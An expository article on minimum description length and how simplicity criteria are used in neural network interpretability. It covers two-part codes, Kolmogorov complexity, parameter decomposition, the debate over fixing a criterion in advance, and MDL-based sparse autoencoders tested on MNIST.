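# Minimum description length and simplicity objectives in interpretability, and whether to fix them in advance

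## Description length and what it can measure in a neural network

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle that the best explanation of a set of data is the one that lets you write the data down in the fewest bits. Statisticians have worked on it since the late 1970s. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have since adopted it because they also have to choose between competing explanations, and they mostly want the simplest accurate one.

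A neural network is a program made mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The network processes each input through a series of layers, using multiplication and addition to compute intermediate numbers, called activations, that differ from one input to the next. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers exactly and still have almost no idea why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain why networks give the answers they do, and its mechanistic branch looks for explanations in their internal workings. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes the eventual goal of this branch as mapping a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.

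It is less clear what counts as a simple explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning. In the strictest sense it offered, which is close to a limit on size, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, a deep enough decision tree is less transparent than a compact neural network, and what counts as "reasonable" is a matter of judgement. MDL replaces that judgement with a count of bits, but the count depends on a code that somebody has to choose first.

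### Two-part codes

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the observation that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model one assumes to have produced them. He proposed to pick the model that makes the description shortest. In the earliest and plainest version, a sender transmits a model M and then the data D with the model's help, at a total cost of

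L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the number of bits used to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number used to describe whatever the model leaves open. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) introduces the idea with strings of 10,000 bits. One string consists of the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and another records the tosses of a fair coin.

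Suppose sender and receiver agree that a model consists of a block of bits and a number of repetitions, and that writing a whole number k takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. (Grünwald gives this scheme for numbers with no known upper limit; the extra bits let the receiver tell where the number ends.) The repeating string then takes 5 bits for the length of the block, 4 for the block and about 24 for the number 2,500. The total is about 33 bits instead of 10,000, and L(D | M) is zero because there is nothing left to correct. The coin tosses almost certainly contain no such repetition, so the sender has to send the whole string as a single block, with the number of repetitions set to 1. This takes about 10,029 bits, slightly more than sending the string as it stands.

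If ten random bits of the repeating string are flipped, a sender who keeps the old model must add a list of exceptions. The list takes about 8 bits for the number of exceptions and 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000) for the position of each, or about 141 bits in all, which brings the whole message to about 174 bits. The sender could instead include the exceptions in the model by transmitting the damaged string as one long block. That model fits perfectly but takes 10,029 bits, so minimising the total message length rules it out. This is how MDL guards against overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern.

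Regularities can also be statistical. If a fifth of the bits are 1s, in no particular order, the model can be a biased coin. Stating the bias to the nearest hundredth takes about 7 bits, and encoding the data then takes about 0.72 bits per symbol, or 7,220 bits.

Most strings cannot be compressed at all, because there are too few short descriptions. Grünwald shows by counting them that at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all strings of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can shrink by more than 20 bits. The bound applies only to a code fixed before seeing the string, because afterwards anyone can design a code that represents that string with the single digit 1.

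### Choosing a code is choosing a prior

A receiver must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Prefix codes ensure this by never using one codeword as the beginning of another, which limits how many codewords can be short. The codeword lengths L(x) must satisfy the Kraft inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all objects x to be at most 1. For example, a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11 has a sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Because the sum is already at its limit, giving c a one-digit codeword would require a longer codeword for a.

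Shares that add up to one behave exactly like probabilities. For every prefix code there is a distribution P, and for every distribution a prefix code, with

L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

up to rounding. An object that costs 10 bits has probability 1/1,024. Whoever chooses a code for models has therefore also chosen a prior, a distribution over models that is in place before any data arrive. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, do this openly. They define the complexity of a network's representation as −log₂ P and recommend a P that gives high probability to the forms they expect people to understand, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones.

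A person can use a code without believing the prior that corresponds to it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the correspondence between codes and distributions as purely formal, since a sender may use a code that matches one distribution while the objects follow another. Grünwald similarly describes MDL's preference for short models as a strategy for learning from limited data, which a person can follow without thinking that simple models are more likely to be true.

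The freedom to choose a code is almost entirely in L(M). Once a model assigns probabilities to data, Grünwald sees only one reasonable code for the data, with length −log₂ P(D | M). There is no comparable rule for choosing the model's code, and the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, which he thought could make the procedure arbitrary. A neural network's weights are also real numbers, so a sender must first round them to some precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. For example, storing a million weights at 8 bits each instead of 32 shortens their description from 32 million bits to 8 million, but slightly changes what the network computes.

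Later versions of MDL avoid the problem by not encoding an individual model. They use either a one-part code built from a family of models or a prequential code, which is based on how well the family predicts each new piece of data from the earlier ones. This removes the arbitrary choice for a large class of statistical problems. It helps less with explanations, because interpretability researchers want to read a written-out hypothesis and these codes don't provide one.

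### Kolmogorov complexity

One way to try to avoid choosing a code is to use the most general one available, a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can generate them, while the complexity of a long run of coin tosses is about the length of the run.

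K depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The constant depends on A and B, not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this using compilers. One can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Prepending this translator to the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer by a fixed amount, and a compiler in the other direction gives the opposite bound. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds a condition that informal statements often omit: both languages must be able to simulate any other with only a fixed increase in program length. A general-purpose language can fail this condition if it requires programs to be written in a wasteful format. The notes also acknowledge that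 c may be large and stops mattering only for long enough strings.

Also, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string, although a search can approach the value from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. Anyone who wants an actual number has to use a narrower code.

### When the data is a network

Statisticians developed MDL for finite, noisy measurements. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a researcher studying a trained network already has a complete and noiseless description of it, namely the network itself. There is no hidden source to infer. The remaining task is a rate-distortion problem, which is to minimise the description's length subject to a bound on its error relative to the original network.

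Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give the definition for a single object x. With C(y) for the complexity of a description y and d(x, y) for the distortion, or error, the quantity of interest is

r(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ },

the fewest bits that keep the error within δ. The damaged string from before can serve as an illustration, with the block code in place of C and the fraction of wrong bits as the error. If δ is zero, the sender must list the exceptions and pays about 174 bits. If δ is 0.001, ten wrong bits in 10,000 are acceptable and 33 bits are enough.

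The two-part sum always gives a bit of error the same weight as a bit of model. In the rate-distortion form, the researcher first sets a tolerance for error, and a high tolerance can make the result worthless. For example, if the tolerance is 0.2 for the string in which a fifth of the bits are 1s, the shortest acceptable description is close to "all zeros". It takes about 30 bits and doesn't describe where the 1s fall.

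The measure of error is also a choice. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe it as selecting the aspects that matter, and give the example of sound files, where a compression scheme can drop inaudible frequencies with little loss. For networks, an explanation can do well on naturally occurring inputs but fail under intervention, when an experimenter alters something inside the network and checks whether the explanation still predicts the result. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of error.

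### Four things to describe

A researcher can try to shorten the description of a network's input-output behaviour, its activations, its weights or the computation it carries out. The shortest description of one of these can be a poor description of another.

A network's behaviour is its mapping from inputs to outputs. Kolmogorov complexity extends directly to this mapping, as the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Grünwald and Vitányi note that confirming that a candidate program computes the function would mean checking infinitely many inputs. In practice, researchers check a sample. A more serious problem is that a short program with the right outputs may work quite differently from the network. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 perfectly predicts the output of a machine that adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, but it is wrong as a description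 of how the machine computes the sum.

Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful (their term is "explanatory") if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Minimising length under a purely behavioural bound favours the formula over the addition, so the measure of error must include the internal steps if the goal is to learn how the network works. When Braun and colleagues fitted a simplified version of a network to the original's outputs, they sometimes also had to train it to match some of the hidden activations, because it could otherwise produce the same outputs in a different way.

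Researchers usually look for those steps in the activations. The data is then a large table, with a row of numbers for each input at each layer. The most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs each row from a few entries of a learned dictionary. A short description of the table gives researchers a vocabulary for what the network represents, but it doesn't explain how the weights turn one layer's activations into the next layer's.

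A network's weights are a fixed list, so a researcher can check a description against them directly, without choosing which inputs to test. Braun and colleagues require their components to sum to the original weights. They note that this is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. But accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since a neuron-by-neuron account of the network is already perfectly accurate. They object that such an account is needlessly long and that neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

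A description of the computation covers only what the network uses on a given input. Lipton noted that the number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. A balanced tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has over a million leaves, but each prediction takes only 20 answers. Something similar may hold for networks. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers. On inputs unrelated to the sky, a researcher should be able to delete that part without changing the output. They therefore aim to shorten the description of the components used on each input, so a network could still score well even if describing all of it took a great many components.

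### Criteria, proxies and regularisers

A simplicity criterion is a rule that ranks explanations from simpler to more complex. Researchers often cannot optimise it directly. For example, Braun and colleagues want components of low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient descent, which fits the components through small successive adjustments, cannot use it. Braun and colleagues instead minimise a smoother quantity, a sum of powers of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction.

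Such a proxy can rank matrices differently from the criterion it replaces. With a power of one half, a matrix with singular values 9 and 0 has rank 1 and scores 3, while a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has rank 2 and scores 2. The second matrix therefore scores as simpler despite its higher rank. Requiring the components to add up to the original weights limits how far a method can exploit this by shrinking the components, but the two rankings still differ.

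Whether a quantity is a criterion or a proxy depends on the researcher's goal. Someone who wants few active features for their own sake can treat sparsity as the criterion. Gauderis and colleagues want short descriptions and add a separate penalty for the effort a reader needs to understand the parts. They class both sparsity and low rank as heuristic proxies. Braun and colleagues doubt that sparsity remains a sound proxy for interpretability when a method takes it to an extreme.

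A regulariser may use the same formula as a proxy, but it acts on the network during training, before there is a trained network to explain. Lasso regression, for example, penalises the absolute size of a linear model's coefficients while fitting them, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If a researcher picks a bad proxy, the explanation will be poor, but they can try again on the same network. A bad penalty during training changes the network itself and may make it less capable.

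## The case for stating a simplicity criterion in advance

If a researcher can always try another proxy on the same trained network, it isn't obvious why they should settle on a criterion before they start. The usual case for doing so combines four claims:

- Accuracy alone can't pick out a good explanation, because the network is already a perfectly accurate explanation of itself.
- A computer that searches for explanations needs a number to optimise.
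- A network that works on new data must be compressible, so there should be a short description to find.
- A criterion written down beforehand stops researchers from fitting a story to whatever they happen to see, and lets them compare one method with another.

### Accuracy alone cannot choose

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability. One case is the circuit, a subset of a network's parts that together perform some task. Researchers often explain a circuit by matching it to a simpler causal model, in which each variable corresponds to a group of neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that without a preference for simplicity, it would be unclear why researchers should look for the simpler model, since the network is itself a causal model.

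The same thing happens with proofs. In the compact-proofs method, a researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy on a task. A brute-force proof, which follows the network exactly as implemented, would be the best possible if only the tightness of the bound mattered, but it takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation allows a proof that takes much less computation without loosening the bound much.

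People who study circuits therefore add a condition on size. Suppose F(C) measures how well a circuit C performs the task, and M is the whole network. The circuit is complete if it and the network perform similarly after any set of parts K is removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K. It is minimal if, for each part v in the circuit, there is some K such that removing v along with K gives a very different performance from F(C∖K). If C is the whole network, it is trivially complete, but it isn't minimal if it contains anything irrelevant to the task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once.

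A preference for simplicity can also be too weak to help. Braun and colleagues start from an idealised count of bits that increases with the number of components an input uses and, weighted by α, with the rank of those components. If α is zero, the decomposition that needs the fewest bits has a single component, the original network.

This claim is hard to dispute, but it only shows that researchers need something besides accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list simplicity as one candidate, along with how well an explanation predicts data its author hadn't seen and how many separate observations it ties together. Some disputes that seem to call for a simplicity criterion are also really about accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. At most one can be right about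 the model's internal steps, so a better test of mechanistic faithfulness could decide between them without considering length. Simplicity matters for choosing among accounts that are all correct, such as a network and a good summary of it.

### A number to optimise

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed what they describe as a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Even a model of that size has too many possible decompositions to search by hand. Gradient descent can search them, but only if someone first specifies a quantity for it to optimize.

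The quantity a search optimises is rarely the criterion itself. Braun and colleagues needed smoother stand-ins for both rank and the number of active components, and they devised two for the number of active components. One keeps a fixed number of the most influential components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. The other lets the number vary and penalises a power of each component's estimated influence. In early trials the penalty worked less well, for reasons they didn't identify. Both were meant to approximate the same criterion, so stating the criterion did not determine what the search would find.

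In their later method, Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the whole computation, but they minimise the description length of the parameters that each input uses, which they call "merely a proxy". They added a penalty to correct one way in which rank is a poor measure of computational complexity, and they suspect there are others. They consider finding a principled, general measure of a component's simplicity an open problem.

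Anyone who automates the search has to specify in advance what to optimise, but they don't have to believe that the quantity they choose defines simplicity. They can judge the results by a different measure, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they separately assess how interpretable their components are. Researchers have also found circuits by hand, without optimising anything.

### Generalisation and compressibility

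A simplicity criterion is more appealing if there is reason to expect that a short description exists. Lucius Bushnaq gave such a reason in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), the transcript of a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had recently published a long critique of interpretability research.

Bushnaq started from the fact that networks can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new examples. A function with that many parameters could match the training data in endless ways, most of which would fail on new data. He argued from Bayesian statistics that a fit which holds on new data must be simple, meaning its description is shorter than the data. If the network has more weights than there were training data points, the algorithm it runs must also have a shorter description than the list of weights.

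Bushnaq's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. A polynomial of degree 175 billion fitted to the same internet text would do terribly on new text, because it would use every parameter to store the training data, much like a lookup table. GPT-3 does well on new text, so Bushnaq concluded that it must be a much simpler function than its size suggests.

On his account, networks manage this because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models, in one common form penalizes a model with d parameters, fitted to n data points, by (d/2) log n. Its derivation assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function. Singular learning theory drops this assumption and replaces d/2 with a "learning coefficient", which can be much smaller. For example, the model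 y = abx has two parameters, but any a and b whose product is 6 give the same line, y = 6x. The settings that fit this line perfectly form a curve instead of a single point, so the model counts as having one parameter.

Segerie objected that some of what a network knows may have no short description. Strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and a chess program might do the same. Bushnaq agreed that networks store some raw data, but thought that a researcher could set it aside, like the contents of a hard disk, and study how the network knows when to look things up. His claim then covers only what remains, and the full description may be long. The bound is also loose, since a description can be shorter than a large body of internet text and still be enormous. In the comments on the transcript, one reader doubted that networks compress much without an explicit regulariser.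 Someone replied that training favours simple solutions even without one, though the bias may mix simplicity with a preference for a certain kind of speed. The answer to this was that the bias exists but may not be strong enough. On this view, training might reduce a trillion parameters to an effective 100 million, which is still far too many for a person to follow, and an explicit regulariser would reduce the number further.

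Bushnaq himself identified the weakest step in the argument as the "leap of faith" from a description that is simple in some sense to one that looks like an algorithm a person could run. Segerie thought the argument was one of the best he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but replied that it doesn't show that people could understand the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this kind of optimism about human understanding as a conjecture the field depends on.

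### Short programs and short explanations

A short program that produces a behaviour is also different from a short account of why the behaviour occurs. This distinction came up in a forum discussion of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which includes Tao Lin's suggestion to penalise a model during training by the length of the shortest explanation of its behaviour. The hope was that the model would then output the information it has learned instead of simulating what a human would say. A reader asked whether the penalty would simply favour short programs.

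The replies gave cases in which the two lengths differ. A short program can compute the SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint) of the first 2,000 primes, but explaining why the hash has that value probably requires the whole calculation. The axioms of arithmetic are short and determine how often primes occur, but justifying that frequency requires a derivation as well as the axioms. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code for a task often produce code that takes longer to explain than to write out.

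A complicated circuit or a long computation can also have a short explanation. If one input variable almost always determines a circuit's output in the cases that matter, a sentence is enough to explain the circuit's behaviour. Similarly, we can prove that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n returns n(n + 1)/2 by showing that the total after k steps is always k(k + 1)/2, and this proof is the same length whether the loop runs for ten steps or a billion.

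Bushnaq's argument from generalisation concerns the length of the program. Even if it succeeds completely, someone who wants to know why the program works needs another argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged this difficulty in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. ARC's plan was to formalise what an explanation is, find sufficiently specific explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC had some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible, but no simple story for why finding the explanations should be tractable, and it considered that step the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

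Experience with real networks hasn't settled the matter either. In another forum discussion, one commenter claimed that people who look closely inside networks keep finding relatively simple structure. A second, who had done interpretability work, said this didn't match their experience. They thought early successes were evidence against networks being either completely uninterpretable or extremely easy to interpret, but that beyond that, people's views on tractability depend largely on priors or evidence from other fields.

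The same commenter suggested asking, more precisely, how long a manual people would need to account for a given amount of a network's performance. They imagined a network with 100 billion parameters and an average prediction error of 2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and a 300-kilobyte manual that accounts for an error of 2.5 nats. If each parameter takes two bytes, the manual is almost 700,000 times shorter than the weights, but it leaves some of the performance unexplained. Anyone can shorten a manual by explaining less, so a claim that networks are simple means little without both the manual's length and the amount of performance it explains.

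The case for a criterion depends less than it might seem on whether a network can be compressed. If a network has no short explanation, a researcher with a criterion will keep finding long ones. That is useful to know, although a failed search can't prove that nothing shorter exists. The generalisation argument mainly affects how hopeful a researcher should be before starting.

### Stating the criterion before looking

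Researchers have repeatedly found that plausible explanations of networks were incomplete or didn't correspond to anything inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring explanations that are hard to vary, an idea they take from David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. A special clause added to rescue an explanation from an awkward result increases k, so it is only worth adding if it improves the accuracy by more. If k is in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the length of a two-part message with the sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit would shorten the message. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders often fail this test, because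 researchers enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification.

The penalty is a safeguard only if the researcher fixes k before seeing the results. Someone who can choose k afterwards can make any explanation they favour short, just as a code designed after the fact can reduce any string to a single digit. But choosing from a limited set of options adds little to the message length. If a researcher lists 1,024 codes in advance and uses whichever turns out to be best, saying which one they used adds 10 bits. The criterion can therefore change from one study to the next, provided that the options are on record before each study begins.

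Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a reason to expect such changes. A behaviour can be explained in terms of neurons, features, circuits or patterns across many units, and they recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis and revisiting it as evidence comes in. They cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but reproducible subspaces, the larger sets of directions that the features occupy. They don't discuss measures of simplicity, but the choice of measure is closely related. A researcher who had permanently defined simplicity as having few features would be counting things that change from one training run to the next.

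Hu and colleagues also guard against explanations fitted after the fact, but without using length. They ask researchers to state what operation a component performs, then derive which quantities should change when someone disturbs it and which should stay the same. This serves some of the purpose of a simplicity criterion, arguably better, since a short explanation can still be wrong. But it can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions.

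Comparing methods is more demanding, because it requires the same measure for all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that agreeing on one concept of simplicity would let researchers plot every explanation on a single graph of accuracy against simplicity. But they distinguish three measures that can rank explanations differently: the number of entities, the description length and the Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose one explanation has 3 parts that take 1,000 bits each, and another has 20 parts that take 20 bits each. The first has fewer entities, but the second has a shorter description, at 400 bits against 3,000. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open question. Agreeing on a bad one would make the comparisons consistent but uninformative. Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, construct a decomposition that needs only one component per input and reproduces every training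 output, but is just a lookup table.

### Three positions on how fixed the criterion should be

Some researchers want one criterion for the whole field. Gauderis and colleagues come close to this by proposing shorter descriptions as the explicit objective of interpretability methods, with measures of faithfulness and complexity as practical substitutes. But their proposal covers only how to split a network into parts, and they leave describing the parts and validating the result for separate treatment.

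Dubova (2025) gives an example from medicine that counts against a single fixed rule. A reasonable starting assumption for an untested drug is the simple one, that it has no beneficial effect. But aspirin has proven effects on the body, so it may be more reasonable to assume that it has several side effects than none. By analogy, a preference for a few separate parts might be a sensible default for a network that nobody has studied, but a poor one when researchers already have evidence that the network's structure is widely distributed.

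A more modest position is that users of each method should openly state a provisional criterion and replace it when it fails. Bushnaq and colleagues treat their own measures of simplicity this way. They take a similar approach to robustness, meaning how well an explanation holds up when an adversary removes supposedly unused components in the most damaging combination. If the standard is too low, explanations of individual inputs won't combine into an explanation of the whole network. If it is too high, the adversary can exploit random noise in unused circuitry to rule out short descriptions that seem good. They suggest asking which removals a user would realistically make, and on which inputs. Researchers with different purposes could then reasonably set different standards.

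The four claims support this modest position better than a universal criterion. A search needs a number each time it runs, and guarding against explanations fitted to the results requires stating the criterion before each study. Only the comparison of methods favours a shared criterion. Even there, researchers could agree on several criteria beforehand and check whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice of criterion.

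Others would do without a formal criterion for now. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a "wait and see" view that gathering evidence in a messy way yields more for the effort at this early stage than pausing to derive deeper theories. The lack of an agreed measure of simplicity gives this view some support, since a field that waited for one would not have started. But researchers who work this way lose the protection of committing in advance, unless they commit to predictions instead.

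Supporters of pragmatic interpretability judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, accepts that this can be worthwhile but argues that usefulness is not the same as understanding, and asks researchers to be honest about which standard they are using. The post raises the concern that an ordinary-language explanation of activations might describe a model as reasoning about being evaluated when the activations encode no such reasoning.

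## Sparse autoencoders as short descriptions of activations

People who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) decide in advance that a good explanation of a network's activations uses few features at a time. Training SAEs this way has produced many features that people can label. But taken to its limit, this simplicity criterion favours a dictionary with a separate feature for each item in the dataset. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) therefore proposed counting bits instead of features.

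### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. For a language model, x might be the 768 activations at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The SAE turns x into a much longer list of numbers z, called the code, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of z is negative. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of z and adds up the results, so only features with non-zero entries contribute. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as mentions of tennis.

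Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, times a weight λ that the researcher sets. Dorrell (2026) notes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the columns of W_dec also need a fixed length. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the columns longer and the entries of z smaller.

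Researchers mostly care about the number of non-zero entries (L0), but gradient descent can't use a count, so they use the sum as a proxy. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this proxy rewards smaller values even when the same features stay active. TopK SAEs avoid the problem by keeping only the k largest entries for each input. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of non-zero entries over a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones.

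L0 can in turn stand in for description length. Someone who wants to send z only has to say which entries are non-zero and what their values are. With D entries in the dictionary and B bits per value, this takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. If D and B are fixed, fewer active features means a shorter message. But D is a setting that the researcher chooses, and a wider dictionary can lower L0 while making each active feature more expensive to name.

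### Why sparsity favours wide dictionaries

Suppose an activation is the sum of two features at right angles, with values 3 and 4. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the values, which is 7. If the dictionary has room for another entry, that entry can point in the direction of the activation itself. It then reproduces the activation with a single value of 5, so L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty falls from 7 to 5 in the same units, while the error doesn't change. Dorrell uses this argument to show that, with unlimited width, the loss has an optimal solution with one dictionary entry for each data point.

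Real dictionaries have limited width, but the same pressure causes feature splitting. A small SAE can have a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE has separate features for base64 digits, base64 letters and so on. The general feature may then disappear, even though a person would probably want to keep it alongside the specific ones.

Dorrell shows that the training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leads general features to stop responding to some specific cases. Suppose one feature means "dog" and another means "labrador", and the second is only ever active together with the first. On text about labradors, both features add to the sparsity penalty. The SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction and switching "dog" off for labradors, which leaves a feature that means "dog, except labradors". Researchers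 call this absorption. In one known case, a feature for words starting with S fails to respond to the word "short". Dorrell proves that at an optimum of the objective, no feature is active only when another one is. He tested this on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the SAE's training data. Splitting is therefore weak evidence that the network itself lacks a general concept.

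Some feature splitting is still useful. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* contrasts two cases from earlier work. In one, a feature for mathematical terminology split into separate features for quantifiers, category theory and other topics. In the other, an SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. L0 can't distinguish a new concept from a combination of old ones because it only counts active features.

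### Counting bits instead of features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) contains an informal early version of the bit-counting idea. The team wanted to know how many entries a dictionary should have, and suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. They measured the information in both the code and the dictionary. On synthetic data with a known number of underlying factors, dictionaries of the correct size gave the best trade-offs between information and error. They thought a similar result on real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

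Ayonrinde and colleagues turned this into an explicit use of MDL. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts, the codes and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The description length is

DL = |z| + |Dec|,

with both terms in bits. The first grows with the number of tokens, while the sender transmits the decoder only once. They assume that the dataset is large enough for the decoder's cost per token to be negligible, and drop the second term.

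They then set a tolerance ε for the error and look for

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε.

In practice, a researcher trains SAEs of several widths and sparsities that all meet the tolerance, and rounds their activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. The description length of a feature is the entropy of its rounded values, which is the average number of bits per token under the best code for that feature alone. The researcher sums these lengths for each SAE and picks the SAE with the smallest total. This procedure uses MDL only to choose among SAEs already trained with an ordinary sparsity objective.

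Minimizing description length can give a different result from maximizing sparsity. Suppose features A and B are each either on or off, and each is on for 10% of tokens. An SAE can represent them with two entries, or with three that never overlap: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry option always has a lower L0. If A and B are independent, L0 is 0.19 with three entries and 0.20 with two, but the three entries take about 0.954 bits per token and the two take 0.938, so MDL selects the two original features. If A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, the three entries take only 0.685 bits, so MDL selects the split.

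### Independent additivity

A compression method can produce very short codes that nobody can read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement called independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their individual explanations. In symbols,

e(Σ zᵢ) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ).

The reason given for this requirement is that a dictionary with D entries has about D²/2 pairs and far more combinations of three or more, too many for a person to keep in mind. Decoders that add up directions, as those of standard SAEs do, meet the requirement. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of one entry could then depend on all the others.

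The requirement also determines how to measure description length. If a reader takes features one at a time, the total should be the sum of the description lengths of the individual features. In the example of A and B, two entries and three entries carry the same information, so a code that could exploit the relations between features would need the same number of bits for both. The preferences in that example come entirely from counting each feature separately. MDL-SAEs therefore rely on an assumption about how people read explanations as well as on compression.

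Independent additivity allows one kind of dependence between features. Features can form a tree in which a child, such as "bird", can be active only if its parent, "animal", is. The sender then transmits information about "bird" only when "animal" is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "other animal", but the saving can be small. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the tree costs 0.569 bits per token and the separate features cost 0.573. A sparsity objective favors the separate features by a much larger margin, since their L0 is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the tree.

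### The MNIST experiment

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the images, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared settings that all reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each non-zero value to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001.

They then compared the description lengths:

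- Narrow SAEs with many active features had long descriptions, mostly because of the number of values to send. Their features looked like small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns over the whole image.
- Very wide SAEs with few active features also had long descriptions, because saying which features were active took many bits. Their features looked like whole digits, close to copies of the training images.
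- The shortest descriptions came from SAEs between these extremes. Their features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several different digits.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and sparsity alone would have favoured the near-copies. But the evidence is limited, because the SAEs described images directly, so there was no network to explain, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at a sample. Leaving out the dictionary's description length is also questionable here. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and each dictionary entry has one number per pixel. If those numbers also take 5 bits each, every thousand entries add about 65 bits per image, which would shift the optimum towards narrower SAEs.

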